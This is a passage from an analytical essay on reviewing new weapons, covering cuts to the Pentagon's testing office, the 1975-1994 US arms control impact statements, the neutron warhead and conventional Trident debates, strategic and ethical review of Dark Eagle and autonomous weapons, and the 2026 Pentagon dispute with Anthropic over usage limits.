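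Hegseth made a broader case in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Defense News. A soldier who waits three more years for a weapon may die for lack of it, and a testing office that looks only at faults will not count that death. This is a good argument for fielding a new weapon if it is better than the old one, but that depends partly on how often the new weapon fails, which can only be learned by testing it.

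*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported another explanation. Unnamed sources told Defense News that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile defence system, had at least partly triggered the cuts. The memo does not mention Golden Dome, and anonymous accounts are weak evidence of motive.

In April 2026 the Pentagon proposed a much larger funding cut. Its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112 million for the office in fiscal year 2027, two thirds less than the year before. Funding for live-fire testing, which examines what weapons do to real targets and how well equipment survives being hit, would fall from $108 million to $11 million. The $76 million line for test activities and analyses would disappear. The document requests 63% more for military research, development and testing overall.

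The budget table includes no reasons for the cut. A law passed for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, so the Pentagon presumably considers $112 million enough. The House spending bill that went before Congress in June 2026 would add only $15 million to the request.

GAO's audit, published on 30 June 2026, found that the staff cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. GAO reported that remaining staff had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and had trouble getting test data for about two months after the contractors left. Defense News adds that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare. The Pentagon needs testers in that area if it wants drones that keep attacking when an enemy jams them.

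The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list for routine reasons, such as having finished testing or been cancelled by the Pentagon. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the faster "middle tier" purchasing route, which includes Dark Eagle. Its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests. GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts, but having fewer testers would also make such a case harder to find.

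Outsiders have also lost access to some of the results. According to the letter from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website by the end of July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that congressional leaders wanted an explanation. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen "operational security", but POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, with no links to them. POGO has since posted links to copies. The law still requires the office to give Congress an unclassified report each year.

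### Learning from weapons in service

Supporters of faster fielding can point out that no test range is much like a war. If 30 units each used 100 small drones in combat, they would produce 3,000 trials against an enemy trying to defeat them. Official testers accept part of this argument. GAO wants programmes to get continuing feedback from users, and DOT&E wants testers of complex software to use performance data from a weapon's whole life. Both would add this evidence to testing before fielding, and neither suggests that it could replace such testing.

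Early use provides evidence only if somebody records what happened, including failures. A drone that loses its radio link may send no pictures of its last seconds, so its users know only that it did not come back. If it hit a civilian truck behind enemy lines, they may never find out. Such missing records would make the weapon look safer than it is. Proposals for a repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons are meant to help with this.

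The mistakes also have to be ones the state can accept. A drone that misses a tank wastes some money, but one that attacks a bus kills the passengers, even if the army has fielded only a few drones. An army can reduce this risk by running the autonomous software without letting it fire. A person chooses each target as usual, the software records what it would have attacked, and analysts compare the two. This gives realistic evidence of how well the software recognizes targets, at little risk, but does not show how the enemy would respond if the drones chose their own targets.

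Fielding a small first batch is useful as a trial only if the state waits for the results before ordering thousands more and is ready to withdraw the weapon if the results are bad. The state also has to act on the results quickly. In 2003 the Army had ten days between the two Patriot shootdowns, and whatever it learned from the first did not prevent the second.

Cheap drones in an ongoing war come closest to meeting these conditions, because units use large numbers of them and makers can change the next batch. Dark Eagle barely meets them. Its crews in Washington State can learn a lot about maintaining the launchers and following orders to fire, and may well find faults that engineers missed. But they won't learn what the missile does to a buried command post unless the Army fires one at a realistic copy, which it could do before fielding the missile.

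## Strategic review and the American attempt to require it

A strategic review assesses how a weapon would affect crises, arms races and the risk of nuclear war. A missile can be lawful, need no senior approval and work perfectly in tests, and still make nuclear war more likely. No treaty requires a strategic review. American law required something close to one between 1975 and 1994, and Congress improvised another in 2006, when the Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on Trident, a submarine missile that had carried only nuclear ones.

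### What a strategic review asks

Reviewers should first ask whether the weapon rewards striking first. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by doing so. Suppose Red thinks there is a probability q that Blue is about to attack. Red loses L₁ if it strikes first, L₂ if it waits and Blue attacks, and nothing if both sides hold off. Striking first costs L₁ for certain, while waiting costs q × L₂ on average, so Red does better to strike when

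q > L₁ / L₂

If L₁ is 60 and L₂ is 100, Red should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If Blue then fields a missile that could destroy many of Red's launchers before they fire, L₂ rises to 200 and Red's threshold falls to 30%, even if Blue has no intention of attacking. Blue can work this out too, which gives it a reason to worry about Red. Leaders don't decide by formula, but this calculation shows how a weapon can make a crisis more dangerous without changing anyone's intentions.

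An enemy might also mistake the weapon for a nuclear one. This danger, called warhead ambiguity, depends on the rest of the arsenal as much as on the weapon. A conventional missile is easy to mistake for a nuclear one if the same submarine carries both.

Even a missile that everyone knows is conventional may threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, or the radars and command posts those forces depend on. A government that fears losing its command posts may let junior officers launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack.

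Rivals may respond to the weapon by copying it, building defences against it or keeping more of their own missiles ready to fire. Reviewers therefore have to ask whether the state could reverse its decision to deploy the weapon, because withdrawing it will not make a rival scrap the missiles it built in response.

Most of these questions are about what people in another country will believe and do, so reviewers cannot answer them on a test range. They have to work from intelligence, war games, and the rival's military writings, past behaviour and diplomats' statements. The answers are judgments, so it matters a great deal who makes them.

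### The law of 1975

In 1974 a House subcommittee examined the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which advised the president on arms control, because members thought it had lost influence. Staats (1977), in *Statements That Analyze Effects of Proposed Programs on Arms Control Need Improvement*, a GAO report, describes the remedy. From November 1975, a request to Congress for money for certain weapons had to include "a complete statement" analysing the programme's impact on arms control policy and negotiations. The requirement covered:

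- nuclear weapons, and vehicles and facilities mainly for delivering them, at any cost;
- other weapons programmes costing more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year;
- any other weapons or technology programme, if the National Security Council (NSC), acting on ACDA's advice, found that it might have a significant impact.

The review requirement covered weapons programmes from research through deployment and modernisation. Dark Eagle's production contract alone is worth more than ten times the old $250 million threshold, and would exceed it even after adjusting for inflation. Cheap software that turned a supervised drone into an autonomous one would probably have needed the NSC's agreement to be reviewed. An ACDA official told GAO that a weapon's cost had nothing to do with how much it harmed arms control, and that some inexpensive weapons could do more harm than multimillion-dollar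 ones.

President Ford's advisers disagreed about whether he should sign the bill. According to *Enrolled Bill S. 1517* (Cannon, 1975), the Defense Department, the NSC staff and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which made nuclear warheads, wanted a veto. The State Department thought the provision should never have passed, but expected Congress to override a veto or pass something worse. The House had approved the final bill by 358 votes to 52.

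The NSC staff objected that because American weapons were usually ahead of Soviet ones, a statement would nearly always have to conclude that the new weapon risked provoking the Soviet Union to catch up. They meant this as a reason not to write the statements, but it also describes an arms race. Their stronger objection was that opponents of a weapon could attack its statement as incomplete, as opponents of federal projects routinely did with environmental impact statements. Congress had already removed part of that risk by barring courts from enforcing the requirement or judging whether a statement was adequate.

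### Who wrote the statements

The law did not specify who should draft the statements, and the arrangements changed every year at first.

| Budget year | Sent to Congress | Main drafters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | August 1976 | Defense Department and ERDA | 16 statements |
| 1978 | January 1977 | NSC staff, from ACDA's analyses; ERDA for warheads | 26 statements, and a list of 76 programmes said to have no impact |
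| 1979 | March 1978 | ACDA | About half of 300 qualifying budget items |

In the first year, the departments that wanted the weapons drafted the statements. ACDA, the State Department, the budget office and the CIA commented, and the NSC settled disagreements. ACDA did not want to draft them because it relied on the Pentagon for information and feared losing access. The agencies chose 16 programmes for statements from at least 70 that qualified. Most statements were no longer than a paragraph and dwelt on the weapon's advantages. They reached Congress after it had authorised the defence budget and just before the final vote on funding.

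The second set of statements was little better than the first, though the State Department added a useful overview. The 76 programmes on the "no impact" list included the Phalanx gun and an Air Force drone project. The Congressional Research Service (1977) judged that about half of the 76 should have had statements. ACDA's director testified that his staff had spent 6,400 hours on that year's work, nearly 250 for each statement sent, and that much of that time went on arguing with other agencies about what the law meant.

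One of those arguments was over the word "negotiations". The Pentagon and ERDA took it to mean talks already under way, while ACDA and the NSC staff also wanted to consider agreements that a weapon might make harder to reach later. The Pentagon's view largely prevailed. This was a serious loss, because current negotiations often don't cover new kinds of weapons.

ACDA's analysts had drawn up a better list of questions, though the agency never formally adopted it. The questions included whether a weapon would reduce instability in a crisis, for instance by improving warning, and whether other states could verify how many had been deployed and what they were for. Others covered existing treaties, current talks and the likely level of violence.

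The January 1977 statement on the air-launched cruise missile was among the best Congress received. Officials reasoned that the missile would add little to either side's ability to strike first, because the bombers carrying it took so long to arrive. They admitted that its range would be hard to verify, since engineers could extend it without outsiders detecting the change. This was real strategic analysis, and the same reasoning would have counted against a fast missile. But officials presented America's technical lead purely as an advantage and did not discuss what would happen once the Soviet Union also had long-range cruise missiles.

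GAO's evidence only partly supports the view that the Pentagon's editing made the statements thin. Its auditors compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the versions Congress received. ACDA's versions were consistently longer, but only a few contained additional criticisms of a weapon. ACDA might have written more boldly or more cautiously for Congress.

A Pentagon official complained to GAO that "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot". Some of the official's colleagues responded by guarding information more closely. They used to answer ACDA's questions by telephone, but now wanted meetings to discuss why it was asking, and sometimes let its analysts read a document but not take notes. ACDA could have appealed, but it needed the Pentagon's help with treaty negotiations, which it considered more important.

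President Carter's administration then gave ACDA the main drafting role. ACDA's *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements* (1977) set out a plan for 32 papers covering about 72 programmes. The sponsors would still describe their weapons and costs, but ACDA would write the analysis. A senior NSC committee would resolve disputes that staff could not. The number of programmes depended heavily on how officials grouped them. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) counted 300 qualifying budget items, twice as many as the statements covered.

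In 1978 the U.S. Congress amended the law to allow one statement for a group of related programmes. This was sensible, since a missile, its warhead and its submarine affect a rival together. The amendment also said more firmly that no funding request should go to Congress without a statement.

### The neutron warhead

The best-known test of the law came in the summer of 1977 and concerned the neutron warhead, a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. The United States wanted it for the Lance, a short-range missile based in Europe, to kill Soviet tank crews with less damage to the German towns around them. A one-kiloton neutron warhead would disable about as many crews by radiation as an ordinary ten-kiloton warhead.

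*The Neutron Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation (Aquino, 1980), follows the dispute almost day by day. On 6 June the Washington Post reported that ERDA's budget included money to produce the Lance warhead. Neither Carter nor the defence secretary had known about the money, and the House committee on spending had already approved it. The statements sent to Congress in January had not covered the warhead, and within three weeks of the article the Post and Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the arms control subcommittee, had pointed out that the legally required statement was missing.

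That omission gave doubtful senators a reason to delay the weapon without opposing it. Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, wanted to cut the money altogether. On 1 July, in a closed session, the Senate voted 43–42 for a substitute from John Stennis, who supported the warhead. The substitute held the money back until Congress had an impact statement and the president had certified that the warhead was needed. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb* described the vote as a defeat for Hatfield, whose cut the substitute replaced.

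ACDA had meanwhile sent its views to the White House. *Weapon 'threat to S.A.L.T.'* (Press, 1977) relayed the Post's report that the agency thought the weapon could endanger talks with Moscow on long-range nuclear arms. ACDA also expected some countries to ask why they should give up a first generation of nuclear weapons while the United States built a second.

The page-and-a-half statement reached the Senate during the debate on 13 July, and Hubert Humphrey waved a copy in the chamber. It concluded that the weapon "has no arms control advantages" and would have a "marginally negative" effect, if any, on the negotiations then under way. It also acknowledged that the weapon might hinder efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

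The paper gave both answers to the main question of whether the warhead made nuclear war more or less likely. It said that a more usable weapon might deter an attack better but might also be more likely to be used. It concluded that the decision to use nuclear weapons would be agonising for any president and that this warhead would not make it easier. Carter had written almost the same words to Stennis the day before, in a letter asking for the money.

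The same disagreement came up in the television debate that evening. Fred Wickner, a Pentagon consultant, argued that Soviet leaders would fear the weapon only if they believed NATO might really fire it. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, replied that nobody could make the threat more believable without making nuclear war more likely. Scoville was right that use of the weapon becomes more likely once a war has begun. But the weapon might make war less likely to begin, and neither man could measure which effect was larger.

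Suppose the warhead cut the chance of a war from 2% to 1% but raised the chance that a war would go nuclear from 40% to 60%. The overall risk of nuclear war would fall from 0.8% to 0.6%. If it cut the chance of war only to 1.5%, the overall risk would instead rise to 0.9%. Whether the warhead reduces the risk depends on small differences between numbers that nobody knows. A reviewer could at least have stated the assumptions that the case for the weapon required.

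*The Neutron Warhead*, an article by the American Army officer Vardamis, raises a point that the statement left out. If Soviet commanders believed the weapon would stop their tanks, they might decide not to attack, or they might begin the attack by destroying the sites where NATO stored its nuclear ammunition. The second response would make a crisis less stable, because NATO would know that it had to use the warheads early or lose them.

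After receiving the statement, the Senate rejected Hatfield's cut by 58 votes to 38. It then voted 74 to 19 to give Congress 45 days to block production, with the agreement of both chambers, if the president chose to go ahead. In September the House rejected a ban on the funding by 297 votes to 109, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 562* (1977).

In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) announced on 7 April that he would defer production. The final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint, and meanwhile the Pentagon would modernise the Lance warhead so that the neutron parts could be added later. European governments had been reluctant to ask for the weapon in public. An aide to Hatfield told Aquino that Carter simply disliked it. The impact statement probably mattered little to the deferral. President Reagan ordered production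 in 1981.

### Why the statements changed so little

Officials could conclude in a statement that a weapon would damage arms control and still request money for it. If they wrote no statement at all, courts could not intervene. Only Congress could enforce the requirement, and a member who wanted a weapon had no reason to insist on a good statement.

The people who knew most about a programme also had the most to lose from a frank account of it. Moving the drafting to ACDA reduced this conflict of interest, but ACDA had less access to information and still had to clear its text with the departments it was assessing. Its director could testify before Congress, but GAO doubted that he could depart from the administration's agreed position. Officials told GAO that by the time a programme appeared in the budget, they had already discussed its effect on arms control. Whether or not they had, the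 statement came too late to shape the decision.

The statements still had some effect. The neutron dispute led to a 12-day delay and an official admission that the warhead did nothing for arms control, which opponents could quote. An NSC official who drafted statements said the work gave people a last chance to raise problems that other meetings had missed. Senators also made spending conditional on a statement. Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 1069* describes a defence bill that allowed no spending on a nuclear warhead for the SM-2, a naval anti-aircraft missile, until Congress had a statement on it. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter printed extracts from the statements for readers weighing up the MX, a large new nuclear missile. Outsiders could argue from the government's own analysis, which they can't do with the Pentagon's senior reviews because those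 are unpublished.

Congress repealed the requirement in April 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved (notes to *22 U.S.C. Chapter 35*). Departments planning such weapons still had to give ACDA detailed information, but nobody had to write an assessment for Congress. ACDA was merged into the State Department in April 1999, under a law described in *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (Nowels, 1998). When the Pentagon next proposed a weapon that might look like a nuclear attack, Congress had to devise its own review.

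### Conventional Trident

In 2006 the Pentagon asked for $127 million to begin fitting conventional warheads to some of its Trident missiles. It planned to arm two of the 24 missiles on each submarine with four conventional warheads apiece. The president could then hit a target almost anywhere within an hour, without using a nuclear weapon or needing a base nearby. Supporters had in mind striking a meeting of terrorist leaders, or a hostile state preparing to launch a nuclear missile.

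The other 22 missiles on the submarine would still be nuclear. A conventional Trident would rise from the same waters as a nuclear one, with the same exhaust and the same kind of trajectory, so Russian officers could not have told the difference before it landed. That May, President Putin warned that such a launch could provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket rising off the coast of Norway and thought it might be a Trident. The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The incident gives some support to Putin's warning, because a single rocket was enough to cause the alarm. It also gives some support to the Pentagon's position, because Russia waited and did not launch, although relations were fairly good in 1995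 and the rocket soon turned away from Russia.

Congress provided only a fraction of the money in the first year. It wanted the defence secretary to consult the secretary of state and explain how other countries could avoid mistaking a conventional launch for a nuclear one. This was effectively an impact statement, and this time most of the money depended on the explanation. The next year Congress refused the Trident request and put $100 million into a shared fund for studying several kinds of fast conventional strike.

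Congress had also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a study. In its 2008 report, *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, the council's committee disagreed with Congress about the danger. It thought Russia was very unlikely to answer one or a few missiles with a nuclear attack, since an American attempt to disarm Russia would need hundreds. Advance notice and other cooperation could reduce the risk further. The committee therefore favoured conventional Trident as the quickest way to get a limited capability, and pointed out that the alternatives would also be somewhat ambiguous.

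The committee's argument is strong for a single peacetime strike on a terrorist camp but weaker for a war with a nuclear power, when Russian or Chinese officers would already expect the worst and a few missiles might be the start of an attack on their leaders. Advance notice could also undermine the strike in the very cases that justify the weapon, because a warning to Moscow might reach the target. Congress never accepted the recommendation.

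### Whether gliders solved the problem

Boost-glide missiles seemed to offer the same speed without the risk of being mistaken for nuclear missiles. The Air Force could launch them from coastal sites that held no nuclear missiles. They would fly lower and flatter than a nuclear warhead, and the United States had no nuclear gliders that they could be confused with. The shared fund paid for work on the HTV-2, which failed in both its test flights, and on a shorter-range Army glider that flew successfully in 2011. Dark Eagle's glider descends from the Army design.

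Acton examined this remedy in *Silver Bullet?*, a 2013 study for the Carnegie Endowment, and found that the debate had focused too narrowly on the warhead. An observer may also be unsure which country a missile is heading for, which Acton calls destination ambiguity. This problem is worse with a glider than with a ballistic missile because a glider can turn. If the United States fired one across the Pacific at North Korea, China and Russia might detect the launch by satellite and wonder for much of the flight whether they were the target.

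Target ambiguity arises after the defender knows which country is under attack. The attacker may be aiming at a conventional air-defence site while the defender believes the target is a nuclear command post nearby. The two may even be the same facility, since some command centres and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Knowing that the warhead is conventional does not help much, because a precise conventional warhead can also destroy a command post.

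Boost-glide missiles therefore reduced one kind of ambiguity, increased another, and left doubts about the target unchanged. They reduced warhead ambiguity only as long as the United States kept nuclear warheads off its gliders and other governments believed that it did. Acton proposed launch notifications and inspections to help convince them. A state could start both before a crisis, when they are most useful.

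### Reviewing a conventional glider today

Dark Eagle's results on the five questions are mixed. It gives both sides some reason to strike first. Each battery has only eight missiles, and an enemy that found the launchers would want to destroy them before they fired. The American commander, knowing this, might want to fire early. Moving and hiding the truck-mounted launchers reduces the pressure on both sides. The force is also far too small to disarm China, which has built more than 300 silos for long-range missiles.

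China has less reason to mistake Dark Eagle for a nuclear missile than Russia had with conventional Trident. The Army has no nuclear weapons of its own and doesn't base its launchers alongside any. A Russian missile would do worse in the same review, because Russia arms gliders with nuclear warheads, and analysts believe Zircon can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

The third question is the most troubling. Planners want Dark Eagle for heavily defended and urgent targets, including command posts and mobile missile launchers. China's Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, so an attack on its conventional launchers could destroy nuclear ones or cut communications with them. Chinese commanders might respond before they knew whether the Americans had meant to hit nuclear forces. The size of this danger depends on the target list, which is secret.

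Rivals' responses are difficult to attribute to a single missile. Russia and China fielded gliders before the United States did, so Dark Eagle did not start the competition. It could still lead China to disperse its launchers, keep more of them on alert or build better warning systems. Better warning might reduce the risk of a hasty launch if it gave Chinese leaders enough confidence to wait.

The Army could withdraw the missile fairly easily while it has only a few batteries. Withdrawal becomes harder once allies have agreed to host launchers and war plans rely on them. A treaty can reverse even a large deployment, as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles did, but only if the rival state agrees to it.

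The case for fielding Dark Eagle resembles Wickner's argument for the neutron warhead. Chinese leaders may be more willing to start a war over Taiwan if they think their air defences and command posts are safe from conventional attack. A missile that can reach those targets from far away makes the war look riskier, and gives an American president an alternative to nuclear weapons and to aircraft that might not get through. The threat to use Dark Eagle is also easier to believe than the threat to use a neutron warhead, because firing it would not cross the nuclear threshold.

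That is a good argument for having some fast, long-range conventional missiles, but it does not show that they have to be gliders. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads could do much the same job, and that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more. However, ballistic missiles would look more like nuclear ones, so using them might bring back some of the ambiguity that ended the plan for conventional Trident.

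A reviewer could reasonably approve a force of two or three batteries, on condition that the United States kept nuclear warheads off its gliders and nuclear command posts off the target list. Several hundred missiles would need a new review because together they could threaten much more of China's nuclear force, even though each would be the same weapon that the lawyers and testers had already approved.

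## Ethical review and who has the standing to refuse

Ethical reviewers consider whether a weapon would be wrong to use even if it passed every other check. Their work partly overlaps with legal review, because the rules against harming civilians began as moral ones. But critics of autonomous weapons also ask who is responsible for a machine's mistake, whether it wrongs people to let software select them to be killed, and whether the weapons make soldiers safer by putting civilians at greater risk.

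### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the responsibility argument in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft would sometimes act unpredictably, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be blamed, and that it is wrong to fight with a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

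The best reply is that somebody usually took the risk knowingly. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it attacks the wrong target once in a hundred times has accepted that risk, as a driver who knows the brakes are bad accepts the risk of a crash. An engineer who hid a failed test is also at fault. Some mistakes could not have been foreseen by anyone, but human control does not guarantee that someone will answer for those either. After the captain of the USS Vincennes ordered the shot that brought down an Iranian airliner, the US Navy disciplined nobody. In 1996 the American government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

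The argument is therefore too weak to rule out autonomous weapons altogether, but it is a good reason to name, before fielding, the person who accepts the remaining risk. Otherwise the commander can later say that senior officials approved the weapon, and the officials can say that it passed its tests.

### Whether death by algorithm offends dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force. He called on states to pause the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. On this view, a killing is worse if nobody involved recognised the victim as a person. A victim cannot plead with software, which only compares sensor readings with a pattern.

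Sceptics reply that nobody can plead with an artillery shell either, and that the gunner may never see the people it kills. A civilian would presumably prefer a 1% risk of death from an algorithm to a 2% risk from a human. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner decided to attack that place at that moment, whereas nobody decided on the particular attack an autonomous weapon makes. This difference is real but one of degree, since a commander who lets a drone search one field for ten minutes is in much the same position as the gunner.

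The dignity objection is strongest against weapons that select people by a sensor profile, and it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles. The ICRC made a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Lawyers dispute whether the Martens clause can prohibit a weapon on its own. If it can, dignity is probably the best ground for invoking it.

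### Whose lives are at risk

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Serbian defences. No allied airman died in combat, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. Critics accused NATO of protecting its crews by putting civilians at greater risk. Lawyers who reviewed the campaign for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague found nothing inherently unlawful in flying that high, but that finding did not answer the moral criticism.

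Autonomous weapons could take this further, because the attacker may have nobody near the fighting. The people in the search area suffer the consequences of any mistake, and leaders who expect none of their own troops to die may go to war more readily.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that replacing soldiers with robots can make civilians safer. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because waiting to see who is inside could be fatal. A robot can wait, since its loss costs only money. This is a good argument if the army programs its robots to wait and accepts losing some. It doesn't address the worry that robots make it too easy to go to war, although that worry applies equally to body armour and long-range missiles.

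### The humanitarian case for autonomy

Arkin also claims more broadly that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, because they feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. If a weapon would prevent wrongful deaths, some of those deaths will happen during a year spent reviewing it, and ethical reviewers have to count them.

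However, fewer mistakes per attack would not be enough. Suppose human operators hit the wrong target in 3 attacks out of 100 and an autonomous weapon does so in 2. Over 1,000 attacks, that would mean 20 mistakes instead of 30. But autonomy frees the people who now fly each drone, and if the same force could then make 2,000 attacks, the number of mistakes would rise to 40. The extra attacks might or might not shorten the war.

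Nobody has published a comparison of human and autonomous error rates in combat, so the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is still a hypothesis. The survey shows that soldiers can be callous, but it is not evidence that software would do better. Soldiers can also refuse. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the troops if they kept killing. An autonomous weapon would carry out an order to massacre civilians just as it would a lawful order, unless its makers had built in a way to refuse.

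Some of the benefits of autonomy don't depend on letting a machine choose targets. In March 2018 the United States gave other governments examples of how autonomy could protect civilians, including munitions that destroy or disable themselves. Another example would be a missile that breaks off its attack when a bus drives into view. Almost none of the ethical objections apply to software that can only call off an attack, and states could field it without first agreeing on other uses of autonomy in weapons.

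### What carries over to hypersonic missiles

A person chooses the command post that Dark Eagle is to hit and can answer for the attack, so the responsibility and dignity arguments add little. Bad target data can still make blame hard to assign, as it did after the strike on the school in Minab, but that is true of any missile.

The objection about shifting risk does apply to Dark Eagle, because its crew fires from far away while people near the target suffer the consequences of any error. If the enemy mistook the attack for a nuclear one, people in countries that had no say in the launch could also die. An ethical reviewer could ask whether it is right to put an enemy's leaders in a position where an honest mistake might kill millions. The strategic reviewer estimates how likely that mistake is, but someone still has to decide how much of that risk a state may impose on people in other countries.

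### Principles that bind only the Pentagon

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It reaffirmed them in 2021, defining "responsible" as personnel exercising appropriate judgment and care and remaining responsible for what they deploy, and "equitable" as taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The principles are policy rather than law, and they affect autonomous weapons mainly through the senior review.

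The principles' status is now uncertain. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon's present leadership calls the Department of Defense. The six-page memo does not mention the principles. It directs officials to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" and to align all existing AI guidance with the memo. Three days later Hegseth said in a speech, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026), a thinly sourced report.

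Defense One (2026) counted ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy would eliminate. The memo's own list includes testing and certification but not ethics. The memo also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, and the ethical principles are not in statute. The principles remain in force on paper, because no public document has repealed them and Directive 3000.09 still cites them.

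Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is an ethical judgment. The humanitarian case for autonomy could support it for a particular weapon, but Hegseth made it in advance for all military AI.

### Named officers, advisers and real ethics boards

The British Ministry of Defence sets out a more detailed procedure in JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI. Each of the ministry's main organisations must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how it applies the ethical rules. Project teams must assess an AI system's ethical risks, plan how to reduce them, and refer the serious ones to more senior people. This partly meets Sparrow's objection, because somebody has accepted responsibility before anything goes wrong. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the system, and JSP 936 gives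 outsiders no power to stop a project.

Britain also has an AI ethics panel that advises the ministry, and France has had a defence ethics committee since 2020, but neither can block a weapon. In 2021 the French committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under a commander's control. France's defence minister had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons in 2019, so the case doesn't show whether the government would give up something it wanted on the committee's advice.

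Hospitals and universities give their ethics boards much more power. Under American federal rules, a board that reviews research on human subjects must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can reject a study, demand changes or halt it midway, and the institution's managers cannot approve a study that the board has rejected. The Pentagon follows these rules in its own research. A board can therefore stop an experiment to protect a soldier who volunteers to test how operators respond to a drone's alarms, but people who live where the military later uses the drone have no such protection.

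A weapons board has good reasons to use different standards from a medical ethics board. Medical volunteers can consent, but the people weapons harm do not, so a board that applied medical standards would have to reject every weapon. Delaying a weapon can also help an enemy, which is seldom true of delaying a medical study. But neither reason explains why military ethics advisers should have no power to refuse at all.

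### When a supplier refuses

Companies can refuse, at least for their own products. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies carried on the work, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 went much further. This account draws mainly on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous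 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The objection was as much technical as moral, and better test results might one day resolve it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

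Hegseth's January memo had turned the Pentagon's demand into general policy. It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

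Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September. The Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models on 11 September, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

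### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under a defence procurement law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures had been taken.

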